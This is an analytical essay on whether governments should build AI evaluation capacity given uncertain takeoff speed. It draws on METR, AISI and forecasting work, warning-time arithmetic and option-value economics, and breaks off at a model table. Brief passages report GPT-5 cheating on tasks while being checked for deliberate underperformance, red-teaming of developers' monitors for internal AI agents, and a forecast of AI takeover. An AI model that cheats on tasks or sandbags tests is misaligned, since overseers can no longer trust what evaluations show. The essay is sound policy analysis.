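# The case for building AI evaluation capacity whether AI progress turns out fast or slow

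## AI evaluation, takeoff speed and the time a warning leaves

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers, the companies that train the most capable models, run evaluations, as do government institutes and non-profits. The most common argument for funding this work is that it gives early warning. For example, an evaluation could show that a model is close to being able to run a serious cyberattack by itself. But AI might improve suddenly, and a warning that comes a week before the danger may be worth very little. How serious this problem is depends on a few quantities that we can roughly estimate.

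### What evaluators test

The most familiar evaluations test a model's abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested advanced models since 2023, gives models hacking problems of graded difficulty. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could solve apprentice-level problems, which suit a person with less than a year's experience. In 2025, models began to complete problems that typically require ten or more years' experience.

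Evaluators use behavioural tests to find out what a model does when it has several options. METR, a US non-profit that measures AI abilities and assesses risks at developers, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. One worry was that the model might do badly on purpose to look less capable than it was, so METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning for signs of this. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), deliberate underperformance was unlikely, but the review found many cases of the model cheating.

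Evaluators test safeguards by red-teaming, which means playing the attacker and looking for a way past the defences. METR has done this with the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, use to watch the AI agents working inside their own companies.

Tests like these take time to put together. Evaluation capacity is the standing ability to evaluate, and it consists of four assets: institutions whose job is evaluation, people with the expertise, access to the models (including unreleased ones), and a shared way of measuring, so that different testers' results can be compared. Such institutions include AISI, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body within the standards agency NIST. The build time is the time needed to create all four assets from nothing.

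### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it. Takeoff could be fast because AI can learn to do AI research, and once it does most of that research, each improvement helps produce the next one. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which this loop compresses what would be many years of progress at the current rate into months.

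Here, a slow takeoff takes years, a middling one takes months, and a fast one takes weeks to days. The best-known middling scenario is *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which would stretch the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%. The think tank IFP's 2026 proposals on automated AI research illustrate the fast case with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was a marked jump in the hacking ability of the best models. In the most worrying scenarios, jumps at least that large would come every week or every day.

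People often confuse how soon takeoff starts with how fast it goes. The two are distinct, but there is some reason to expect them to be linked. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* explains that AI could speed up its own improvement through better software, better chip designs or more chip production. These feedback loops run at different speeds, and AI will probably automate the faster ones earlier. A takeoff that starts soon is therefore more likely to be fast and driven by software, which would give institutions less time to react.

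### What the evidence of 2026 supports

The most important recent evidence comes from a small METR team that spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary of the findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Growth in training compute (the computation used to make a model) did not explain the change, and METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

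The estimate of "twice" ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the sample includes other developers' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

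Still, doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take far more than twice the research labour, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from training compute and better methods. Compute has not sped up, so methods would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. (If methods had supplied half of the old growth, the figure is exactly three.) Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. On a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure further. Cotra estimates about ten, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. If AI really does multiply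 research labour tenfold, the feedback loop behind takeoff has already started, and simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Forecasters now expect much faster AI progress than they did before. The AI Futures team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November 2026. In their revised forecasts, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

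These forecasts may rely too heavily on one company's numbers. The main question is whether the feedback loop between better models and faster AI research strengthens with each cycle, even with computing power held fixed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines each link in that loop. Better models now clearly provide much more research labour. It is less clear whether more labour will keep producing more progress, because experiments need computing power, which could become a bottleneck a little later on. METR's findings are evidence against an immediate bottleneck, but they don't rule out a milder one that arrives later, which Davidson always found more plausible. Davidson therefore updated strongly towards full automation of AI research coming soon, but only moderately towards runaway acceleration after it. Even without runaway acceleration, Davidson expects automation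 to make progress two to three times faster.

Other evidence suggests that AI is worse at research than the speed-up implies. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to devise a training technique as good as one in a new paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the paper's gain, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test is an early version and covered only one technique, but it is much closer to research than a coding benchmark is. Epoch AI, the research group that published the test, found in separate work that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and might not extend to messier work.

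Developers also report a stronger speed-up than outsiders have measured. IFP points out that Anthropic's benchmarks put its Mythos models on a new, higher trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in overall capabilities as of August 2026. By the end of November, Google DeepMind was crediting Gemini's advances to AI improving itself, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*.

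Of the three cases, a takeoff of months seems the best supported. The forecasts that rely most on METR's findings describe one, though the sceptical results leave plenty of room for a takeoff of years. Nobody has measured anything that implies a takeoff of weeks or days. That case rests on the possibility that the loop strengthens sharply once people are no longer part of it, but it would be rash to dismiss it for lack of measurements. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress.

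### The arithmetic of a warning

Warning time is the time between a test first showing that danger is near and the danger being present. Response time is the time decision-makers need to act on the warning. What matters is the difference:

usable warning = warning time − response time

When ability grows by doubling, warning time is the number of doublings left multiplied by the length of each. If evaluators find a model at a quarter of the dangerous level, the danger is two doublings away. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) finds that models' time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. At that rate, two doublings take a little over seven months. If a government needs three months to confirm the result,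 settle on a measure and get a developer to comply, it finishes with about four months to spare.

If ability instead doubles every two weeks, the same test result, at a quarter of the dangerous level, gives four weeks of warning. The government still needs three months to act, so it acts about nine weeks after the danger arrives.

The break-even point is a doubling time of six and a half weeks. The current doubling time is well above that, but it has been getting shorter. METR (2026) had earlier estimated it at about seven months for the period from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the same result would have given fourteen months of warning, twice what it gives now.

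Evaluators could raise the alarm earlier, but if AI capabilities doubled every two weeks, they would have to raise it so early that a government would probably not act. A three-month response would span six and a half doublings, so the alarm would have to come when the model was at about a ninetieth of the dangerous level. If danger began with models that could do ninety-hour tasks, evaluators would be asking a government to act because of a model that could do one-hour tasks.

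The comfortable case is also less comfortable than the sum makes it look. A takeoff is by definition a period when progress speeds up, so the doublings are unlikely to stay the same length. If the first takes 3.6 months and the second half as long, the four spare months shrink to about two and a half. Measurement error can do more damage than that. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time barely moves under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the spread between people, could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. Suppose the danger point is fixed and the model is really 2.3 times as capable as it measured. Then it has less than one doubling to go. That takes just under three months, and the usable warning is gone. (An error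 in the other direction would add about four months, but nobody would know that they had them.)

Events at Anthropic in 2026 show that response time has to cover arguments about whether a threshold has been met, as well as the action that follows. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, which is slightly more than one doubling at the current pace. Even then, there was disagreement about a separate threshold, for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra compared METR's findings with the company's own definition and concluded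 that it already had.

These calculations all assume that someone competent is already in place to run the test. If nobody is, build time comes first, and the warning never arrives. AI may yet shorten the build time by designing tests, but when METR had models design new evaluations in 2026, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

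In a slow takeoff, early warning can more or less justify the expense of evaluation capacity by itself. In a moderately fast one it might, if the measurements are good and the government acts quickly. In a fast takeoff, which nobody can rule out, the usable warning may be zero or negative, so the capacity would need some other purpose to justify it.

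## The argument and its premises

The case for building evaluation capacity at any takeoff speed has five premises:

1. Nobody knows how fast takeoff will be.
2. Evaluation capacity takes years to build, and governments cannot improvise it in an emergency.
3. Some of its uses do not depend on warning.
4. It costs little compared with what is at stake.
5. It does not make a fast takeoff worse.

Some of these have much better support than others, and people who accept all five can still disagree about what follows.

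### How strong each premise is

Premise 1 is easy to accept for now. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. IFP adds that fully automating AI research might only keep progress at its current rate. But the premise could stop being true. Another year of findings like METR's at Anthropic would narrow the range of plausible speeds, probably towards the faster end, and so weaken an argument that rests on not knowing the speed.

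The most direct test of premise 2 is a pilot by Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They wrote crisis scenarios of four types: loss of control over an AI system, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyber attacks that use AI. For each scenario, they asked whether a government could use a given capability in time if it hadn't prepared. They thought it couldn't in the vast majority of cases. Existing agencies could take on some of the work in the biological and cyber scenarios, but much less in the other two types. This is weak evidence, since the team assessed only 13 of 65 capabilities and rated each at most twice. It also supports only half of the premise, because a capability that a government can't produce within days might still take months to build rather than years.

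Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, describe how the government improvised its response to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later it banned access to Mythos worldwide, and it lifted the ban at the end of the month. Leicht and Phillips-Robins take this as a reason to prepare standards and evaluation protocols well in advance. However, the government already had people who could test models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered CAISI their models for testing before release since 2024. The government seems to have lacked an agreed way of acting on the results. How long AISI and CAISI took to become useful would be better evidence for premise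 2 than the Mythos case.

Some of the benefits covered by Premise 3 arrive before takeoff begins. IFP recommends building government expertise immediately because it would help with many AI risks even if nobody ever fully automates AI research. The other benefits would have to come during the takeoff, for example if experienced testers could quickly work out what a new model can do. These are harder to demonstrate because no government has yet had to respond to a takeoff.

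Premise 4 is fairly safe as far as money goes. IFP's minimum budget for CAISI is $84 million a year. Diverting skilled people is a bigger drawback than the spending, since many of those who could design a good evaluation could be doing safety research instead.

Premise 5 gets the least attention and may be the weakest. Developers use tests as targets. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe benchmarks as the main scaffolding for progress in AI research, and cite work showing that many tests of harmlessness mostly measured general ability. A better test of a dangerous skill could therefore help someone train a model that has it. Forecasts can also become targets. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to meet. Evaluation could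 also make people overconfident or give a government a tool to misuse.

### Two conclusions that people run together

People use these premises to support two conclusions. One is that evaluation capacity is worth building because we don't know how fast takeoff will be. The other is that it would be worth building even if we knew takeoff would be fast.

The conclusion about uncertainty is much easier to defend because it doesn't need premise 3. Even if evaluation capacity turns out to be useless in a fast takeoff, it could still be a good investment if a slower takeoff is likely enough and early warning would be valuable in that case. A takeoff of months or years currently has better support than one of weeks, so this conclusion is reasonably well founded if the costs and harms are small.

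Suppose we knew that takeoff would last a week. Uncertainty about speed would no longer support the argument, and warning would have almost no value. Any remaining value of evaluation capacity would have to come from its other uses, so the conclusion would rest entirely on premise 3. Premise 5 would also matter more, because if the benefits were small, a little harm could outweigh them.

Long build times are therefore a problem for the argument as well as a reason to hurry. If capacity takes three years to build and takeoff begins in one, most of it won't exist when it's needed. Sarma and colleagues, who recommend investing in independent evaluation, accept that many of their proposed investments would not mature in time to be useful under the shortest credible timelines. They treat this as a reason for urgency, which is fair, but urgency may not shorten three years to one. The start date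 of takeoff matters more here than its speed, since even a week-long takeoff would leave time to prepare if it began in 2032, but mostly wouldn't if it began in 2027. A takeoff that starts soon is also more likely to be fast.

Governments would start with some capacity, but partly built capacity may be worth less than its share of the whole. In some of the loss-of-control scenarios that Mengesha and colleagues examined, as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities had no substitute, so lacking any one of them would ruin the response. A half-prepared government could do more in the biological scenarios, where few capabilities were indispensable.

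### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, make the most ambitious version of the argument in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. Besides evaluation, their proposals include reporting rules, whistleblower protection, better security at developers and, above all, hiring.

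The essay's argument has four premises. The first is that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could realistically arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them. The third is that a technology this powerful, with both military and civilian uses, will inevitably need some government oversight. The fourth is that the institutions for that oversight will take years to build, so governments have to start before the technology arrives.

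None of these assumptions is about how long takeoff lasts, which is a serious omission because an option is useful only to someone who has time to exercise it. The essay therefore makes a much better case for preparing under uncertainty than for preparing for a takeoff that lasts only days.

Winter and Bullock contrast their approach with three others, one of which is to leave AI to the market. They reply that few libertarians would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and that governments won't leave AI alone either if it matters as much to armies as nuclear fission did. Governments will step in eventually, and unprepared ones are likely to be heavy-handed or incompetent.

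Another approach is precaution, which in its strictest form would ban a technology until its makers prove it safe. Winter and Bullock object that this ignores the harm regulation can do. They also doubt that restricting AI in democracies would make catastrophe less likely in the long run, because authoritarian states would keep developing it and powerful AI might prevent a war or a pandemic.

Anticipatory regulation, in which officials try to write suitable rules before a technology arrives, requires more foresight than governments have. In 1992 the United States passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and personal computers soon made it mostly obsolete. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model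 built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

Tests go out of date too. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release. If governments want to keep their options open, they need a stock of existing tests less than they need people who can keep making new ones.

### What the 95% claim can justify

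The proposal is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would set almost no limit on the money, work or political capital that governments put into keeping their options open. They argue that even with a 95% chance that the money for a given measure would be wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect on the most important invention in history would justify the cost a thousand times over.

A measure that costs $100 million and has a 5% chance of success breaks even if success is worth $2 billion. If a good transition to advanced AI is worth ten years of the world's economic output, or very roughly $1,000 trillion, a successful measure only has to improve the outcome by one part in 500,000. To repay its cost a thousand times over, success has to be worth $2 trillion, or one part in 500. Some measures might manage that, but "some positive impact" could be far smaller, and Winter and Bullock don't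 estimate the size of the impact for any of their proposals.

The bigger problem is that almost any proposal can pass the break-even test. The same calculation would favour research on controlling AI, stockpiles of protective equipment, or inspectors to enforce a ban on training new models. To choose between them, a government needs to know how likely each is to work and how much good it would do per dollar. The 95% claim provides neither, so it can't show that evaluation is the best use of the money.

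The ranking matters because a government can't do everything on the list, and talent limits it more than money does. Winter and Bullock call recruiting and keeping top talent the most important factor in building capacity, and an expert who joins a testing institute is not available for other work. Political capital is also limited.

The claim also assumes that a failed measure wastes effort but does no other harm. If a measure has a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is zero however high the stakes are, because higher stakes increase the harm as much as the benefit. Winter and Bullock sensibly limit their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, but this makes the argument depend on premise 5. They defend that premise mainly by arguing that reporting rules, evaluations and hiring reforms are mild and not easily abused.

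Mengesha and colleagues illustrate how a government could rank its options instead. They rate how well each capability would work in each scenario, whether anything could replace it, and how much it would harm third parties. The government then chooses a rule for which capabilities count. Under most rules, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top. But when only capabilities that could stop the crisis counted, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%. The team treats these figures as tentative, which is appropriate given how few ratings there were. Still, they illustrate that a government may have to choose between capabilities that help a little in most crises and those that could stop the worst ones.

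### The low-regret version

IFP's proposals are more modest. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, recommend 23 policies and set five criteria for choosing them. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
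- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks turn out to be unlikely
- avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

Unlike the 95% claim, these criteria rule out some policies. A ban on new data centres fails, for example, because it would also hold back useful applications of AI. The last two criteria partly protect premise 5, but they don't address overconfidence or tests that developers use as training targets. The criteria also don't rank the policies that pass, so if Congress were willing to fund only five of the 23, it would need another way to choose them.

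The criterion about low costs and clear benefits resembles premise 3, but it addresses a different mistake, which is preparing for an acceleration that never comes. A government could also regret its preparations if the acceleration came too quickly for them to help, and none of the five criteria covers that case. The criteria support building capacity when the speed of progress is uncertain, but they have little bearing on whether capacity would be worth building if we knew takeoff would be fast.

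The proposal most relevant to a fast takeoff is that CAISI write guidelines in advance for the "day after" explosive growth in AI capabilities. These would include if-then commitments, which are promises or rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, such as a test result. If a model crossed a risk threshold, the government and developers would consider moving researchers and computing power from automated AI research to safety work, defences and wider use of existing AI. This planning shortens the response time because people have done the drafting and some of the arguing beforehand. It might make a difference in a takeoff of several weeks. In a takeoff of days, it would probably help only if developers had agreed to act without waiting for the government.

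### Objections from both directions

Advocates of permissionless innovation doubt that governments need to prepare at all. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the view of Adam Thierer, the approach's best-known defender, that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* cites Mythos as an example, because Anthropic found the problem in its own testing and acted on it without a government mandate.

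But Mythos was an easy case. As Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out, software companies could use private access to the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software, and a few weeks' head start might have been enough. Vaccines and protective equipment take much longer. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also think libertarians should want the government to have more expertise, because if officials can't check whether an openly released model is safe, national security agencies will easily persuade them to ban it.

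The free-market critics have a stronger argument when they say that voluntary testing won't stay voluntary. When the White House issued its order in June 2026, CEI's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* warned against letting voluntary collaboration turn into an unofficial system of AI governance. ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) warned of informal gatekeeping that would favour established companies. Later that month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the order had in practice created a licensing regime. The James Madison Institute would keep CAISI's voluntary tests and deny the government coercive power over models. This position is coherent, but a testing institute can't stop the rest of the government from using other powers, as the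 Mythos ban showed.

People who want binding limits now have the opposite worry, that "build capacity first" means delay. The AI Futures Project wants to put off superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Just Security has argued for a power to pause deployments when capabilities cross pre-defined lines, and criticised California's current law, SB 53, for only requiring companies to report how they are addressing the risks. Advocates of binding limits worry that developers can endorse more evaluation because it doesn't require them to stop anything today. Casper and colleagues describe a precedent, in which the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to hold off regulation.

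The same dispute arose over "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,200 AI company employees. They asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz praised the separation of these two requests because it let people sign without agreeing on when to act. He quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was glad the letter existed but accused it of "softpedaling" the danger.

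Winter and Bullock reply that people who want strict limits should back capacity anyway, since a treaty banning frontier AI development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Bullock (2026) concedes that for these people the proposal "does not go far enough", but expects them to prefer it to the status quo. That is probably right if capacity and limits don't compete, but they might. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) stresses the importance of early policy windows, and if Congress passes only one major AI law in the next few years, a law that only funds testing could take the place of one that sets limits.

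Governments can build capacity without putting off regulation. Casper and colleagues want them to regulate now, starting with rules that make it easier to identify and study the risks. Legislators could also write the limits into the same law as an if-then rule. Winter and Bullock list such rules among their flexible tools, but don't propose a condition that would trigger them. Setting a condition in law would address much of the complaint about delay, but somebody would still have to decide when it had been met. Judging by the dispute over Anthropic's thresholds, that could take months.

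## Option value and the cost of waiting

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, with better information, beyond the expected value of any single choice made now. Winter and Bullock's "radical optionality" is based on this idea. Economists developed the theory largely to explain why people facing uncertainty should wait before committing themselves, so it may seem an odd reason to build anything early. The argument for building now still holds, mainly because evaluation capacity takes a long time to build, but it is weaker than its supporters might hope.

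### Why uncertainty usually favours waiting

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. Under an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the government should build if the benefits exceed the construction cost and the value of the lost recreation. McDonald and Siegel think this is a mistake because the government can postpone the canal but can't restore the park after building it.

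Suppose the canal costs 100, including the damage to the park, and its benefits will turn out to be either 180 or 60, with equal probability. The expected benefit is 120, so building now gains 20 on average. If the government will learn the true figure in a year, it can wait and build only in the good case, for an expected gain of 40. Even if the delay causes 5 of flood damage, waiting is worth 35, which is 15 more than building now.

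In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the economist Claude Henry both applied this reasoning to the natural environment. According to *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, Henry found that a rational person who expects to learn more before a later choice will take a more reversible position today. Participants in that paper's experiment behaved much as Henry predicted.

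The OECD defines quasi-option value, Arrow and Fisher's concept, as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. The canal is worth 35 if you wait and learn and 15 if you wait without learning, so its quasi-option value is 20. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* uses a different measure, which is 15 for the canal. Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics* that quasi-option value is the value of learning if you wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's measure is the net value of waiting. The net measure is more useful for AI evaluation because the main dispute is about what would be lost by waiting. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, draws from this comparison the rule that one should invest only when deferring the project costs more than the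 information gained by waiting is worth.

The value of waiting can be large. Carruth, Dickerson and Henley (1998), in *What Do We Know About Investment Under Uncertainty?*, set out the standard model, in which a project has a fixed cost *I* that the investor can't recover, and a value *X* that changes by random percentages over time. The investor should wait until *X* reaches

X* = I × b / (b − 1)

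where *b* is a number greater than 1. If the project's value has no tendency to rise or fall, b = ½ + √(¼ + 2ρ/σ²), where ρ is the discount rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of the yearly changes. With a discount rate of 2% and volatility of about 14%, *b* is 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With volatility of 20%, the project has to be worth 2.6 times its cost.

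McDonald and Siegel calculate that, with the 14% figure, a project that would only break even today is worth 25 cents per dollar of its cost to someone who can wait. Companies seem to respond to uncertainty in roughly this way. Carruth and colleagues reviewed the empirical studies and concluded that greater uncertainty generally goes with less investment, though they had doubts about how reliable the methods were.

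Applied directly to AI, this advice seems to count against building evaluation capacity now. The speed of takeoff is highly uncertain, so perhaps governments should wait until they know more.

### Paying for a later choice

Building a testing institute mostly creates choices, unlike building the canal, which removes one. Stewart Myers described investments of this kind in *Determinants of corporate borrowing* (1977). Many of a company's assets are opportunities to grow, which resemble call options, or rights to buy something later at a set price. For example, a company might build a small pilot plant, even at a loss, so that it could expand quickly if the product sold well. The value of such an asset depends on what the company later decides to do.

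Evaluation capacity works in a similar way. A government with good testers can later restrict one dangerous model and leave the others alone. Without them, it has to restrict every model, restrict none, or guess which ones are dangerous. Henry's result then seems to favour building the capacity, because a government can close an institute it doesn't need but can't recover the years it spent without one.

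This explains why capacity might be worth having, but not why a government should build it now. The money and effort still mostly can't be recovered, and a government that could create a competent institute overnight would do best to wait until it needed one. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) points out that most investment spending is hard to reverse and can be delayed, and the usual case for waiting depends on both features. Evaluation capacity takes so long to build that delaying it would probably lose much of its value.

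### How build time changes the advice

Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange studied the effect of build time in *Investment Lags* (1996). In models without a lag, a company can start producing the moment prices rise, so it gives up little by waiting. If a factory takes six years to build, a company that waits could miss several very profitable years. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more costly because very high prices become more likely, while a company that builds early can limit its losses from very low prices by shutting the factory.

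*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) models an electricity company that must meet uncertain demand. Each kilowatt of unmet demand costs the company $250 a year, and each kilowatt of unused capacity costs it $100 a year. If a plant takes one year to build, raising uncertainty from very low to high makes the company delay construction by about a year. If a plant takes eight years, the same increase makes it build slightly earlier.

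A company that can build instantly only has to worry that demand will disappoint and leave it with an unused plant, which uncertainty makes more likely. A company with a long build time also has to worry about shortages, and the effects of these two risks on when it should build roughly cancel out. If the company doesn't discount the future at all, they cancel exactly once the build time passes about ten months, so uncertainty no longer affects when it should build.

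For AI evaluation, an unused plant corresponds to a testing institute that turns out to be unnecessary, and a shortage to a dangerous model that nobody is competent to assess. The shortage is probably far more than two and a half times as bad, which affects when to start building. When Bar-Ilan and colleagues doubled the cost of unmet demand, the company with an eight-year build time began construction with about 300 more megawatts of capacity in hand, equal to about ten months of demand growth.

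### When build time is not enough

*Entry, Exit and Scrapping Decisions with Investment Lags* (Sødal, 2001) found that a technical error had affected all the numerical results in Bar-Ilan and Strange's *Investment Lags*. Their reasoning was sound, but the effect was weaker than they had thought. In Sødal's corrected example, a company facing no uncertainty should enter a market when the price reaches 1.025. With volatility of about 32% a year, it should wait for a price of 1.586 if there is no build time, but enter at 1.112 if the build time is six years.

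The long build time therefore makes uncertainty a much weaker reason to wait, but does not eliminate it. The original paper reported an entry price as low as 0.960, which would have made uncertainty a reason to build. But Sødal found that, at the level of uncertainty where this result appeared, the build time would have to exceed twelve years before uncertainty lowered the entry price below 1.025. Evaluation capacity takes years to build, but nobody suggests that it takes twelve. The case for building therefore still has to rest on what the capacity would achieve.

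The answer also depends on being able to stop the project. Bar-Ilan (2000), in *Investment with an arithmetic process and lags*, found in a simpler model that if the company can't abandon the project, the length of the lag makes no difference to the best plan. Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, found that a lag overturns the usual advice only if the project is sufficiently reversible or its value grows fast enough. Governments can close a testing institute more easily than dismantle a canal, but public bodies are often hard to close once other people rely on them. An institute with a fixed term or a review date would fit the theory better than a permanent one. The argument is stronger on growth, because good tests should become more valuable as models become more capable.

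Very large uncertainty may also weaken the effect. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) found that with a long enough lag, more uncertainty encourages investment up to a point, then discourages it. Estimates of takeoff speed range from days to years, which could well be enough uncertainty to discourage investment. It is hard to be sure, because economists designed these models for companies facing fluctuating prices, whereas takeoff would happen only once.

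The opportunity to build could also disappear suddenly. McDonald and Siegel include this possibility in one version of their model, where it has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the example where an investor should wait until a project is worth twice its cost, a 10% yearly chance of losing the opportunity would lower that threshold to 1.33 times the cost. The possibility of a sudden takeoff is therefore a reason to hurry, but only if capacity built beforehand would still be useful.

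The argument for building early also fails if building takes so long that takeoff begins before the capacity is ready. If a government could assemble a good team in a few weeks, perhaps by hiring an existing one, the usual case for waiting would return.

### What a test result is worth

Much of the value of evaluation capacity lies in the information it produces. In 1966, the decision theorist Ronald Howard worked out how to calculate the value of information. It is the expected result of your best choice with the information minus the expected result of your best choice without it. If you would do the same thing whatever you learned, the value is zero.

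Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, and delaying any model long enough to make it safe causes a loss of 5. Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 10, so the government should delay it and accept the loss of 5. With a perfect test, the government delays only dangerous models, which reduces the expected loss to 0.5. The test is therefore worth 4.5, all of which comes from releasing safe models sooner.

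Now suppose the test detects only half of dangerous models, though it never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of danger is still about 5.3%, so releasing the model has an expected cost of 5.3, which is more than the cost of a delay. The government should therefore delay the model whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing. If officials treated a clean result as proof of safety and released the model, the overall expected cost would be 5.25, slightly more than if they had delayed the model without testing it. That harm would come entirely from misinterpretation, because a person who interprets a result correctly never loses by having it.

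Even an accurate result also has no value as information if it arrives too late for anyone to act on it. This might happen in a fast takeoff, when a test correctly shows that a model is dangerous. How late is too late depends on who is responding. If a result arrives a week before the danger, a government that needs three months to respond can't use it, but a developer that can stop using the model within an hour might.

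The case for waiting also depends on whether information arrives without investment. In the canal example, the government learns the benefits just by waiting a year. A drug company has to run trials to find out whether a drug works, so uncertainty gives it a reason to start early. Evaluation is more like the drug trial, because much of what anyone knows about the pace of AI progress comes from evaluators' measurements, such as METR's time horizons. A government that waits for better evidence about takeoff speed before funding evaluators may be waiting for evidence that only evaluators can provide.

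### A model with three takeoff speeds

The following model compares a government that builds capacity now with one that starts only when the danger is clear. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Takeoff | Probability | Value if built now | Value if begun late | Advantage of building now | Advantage × probability |
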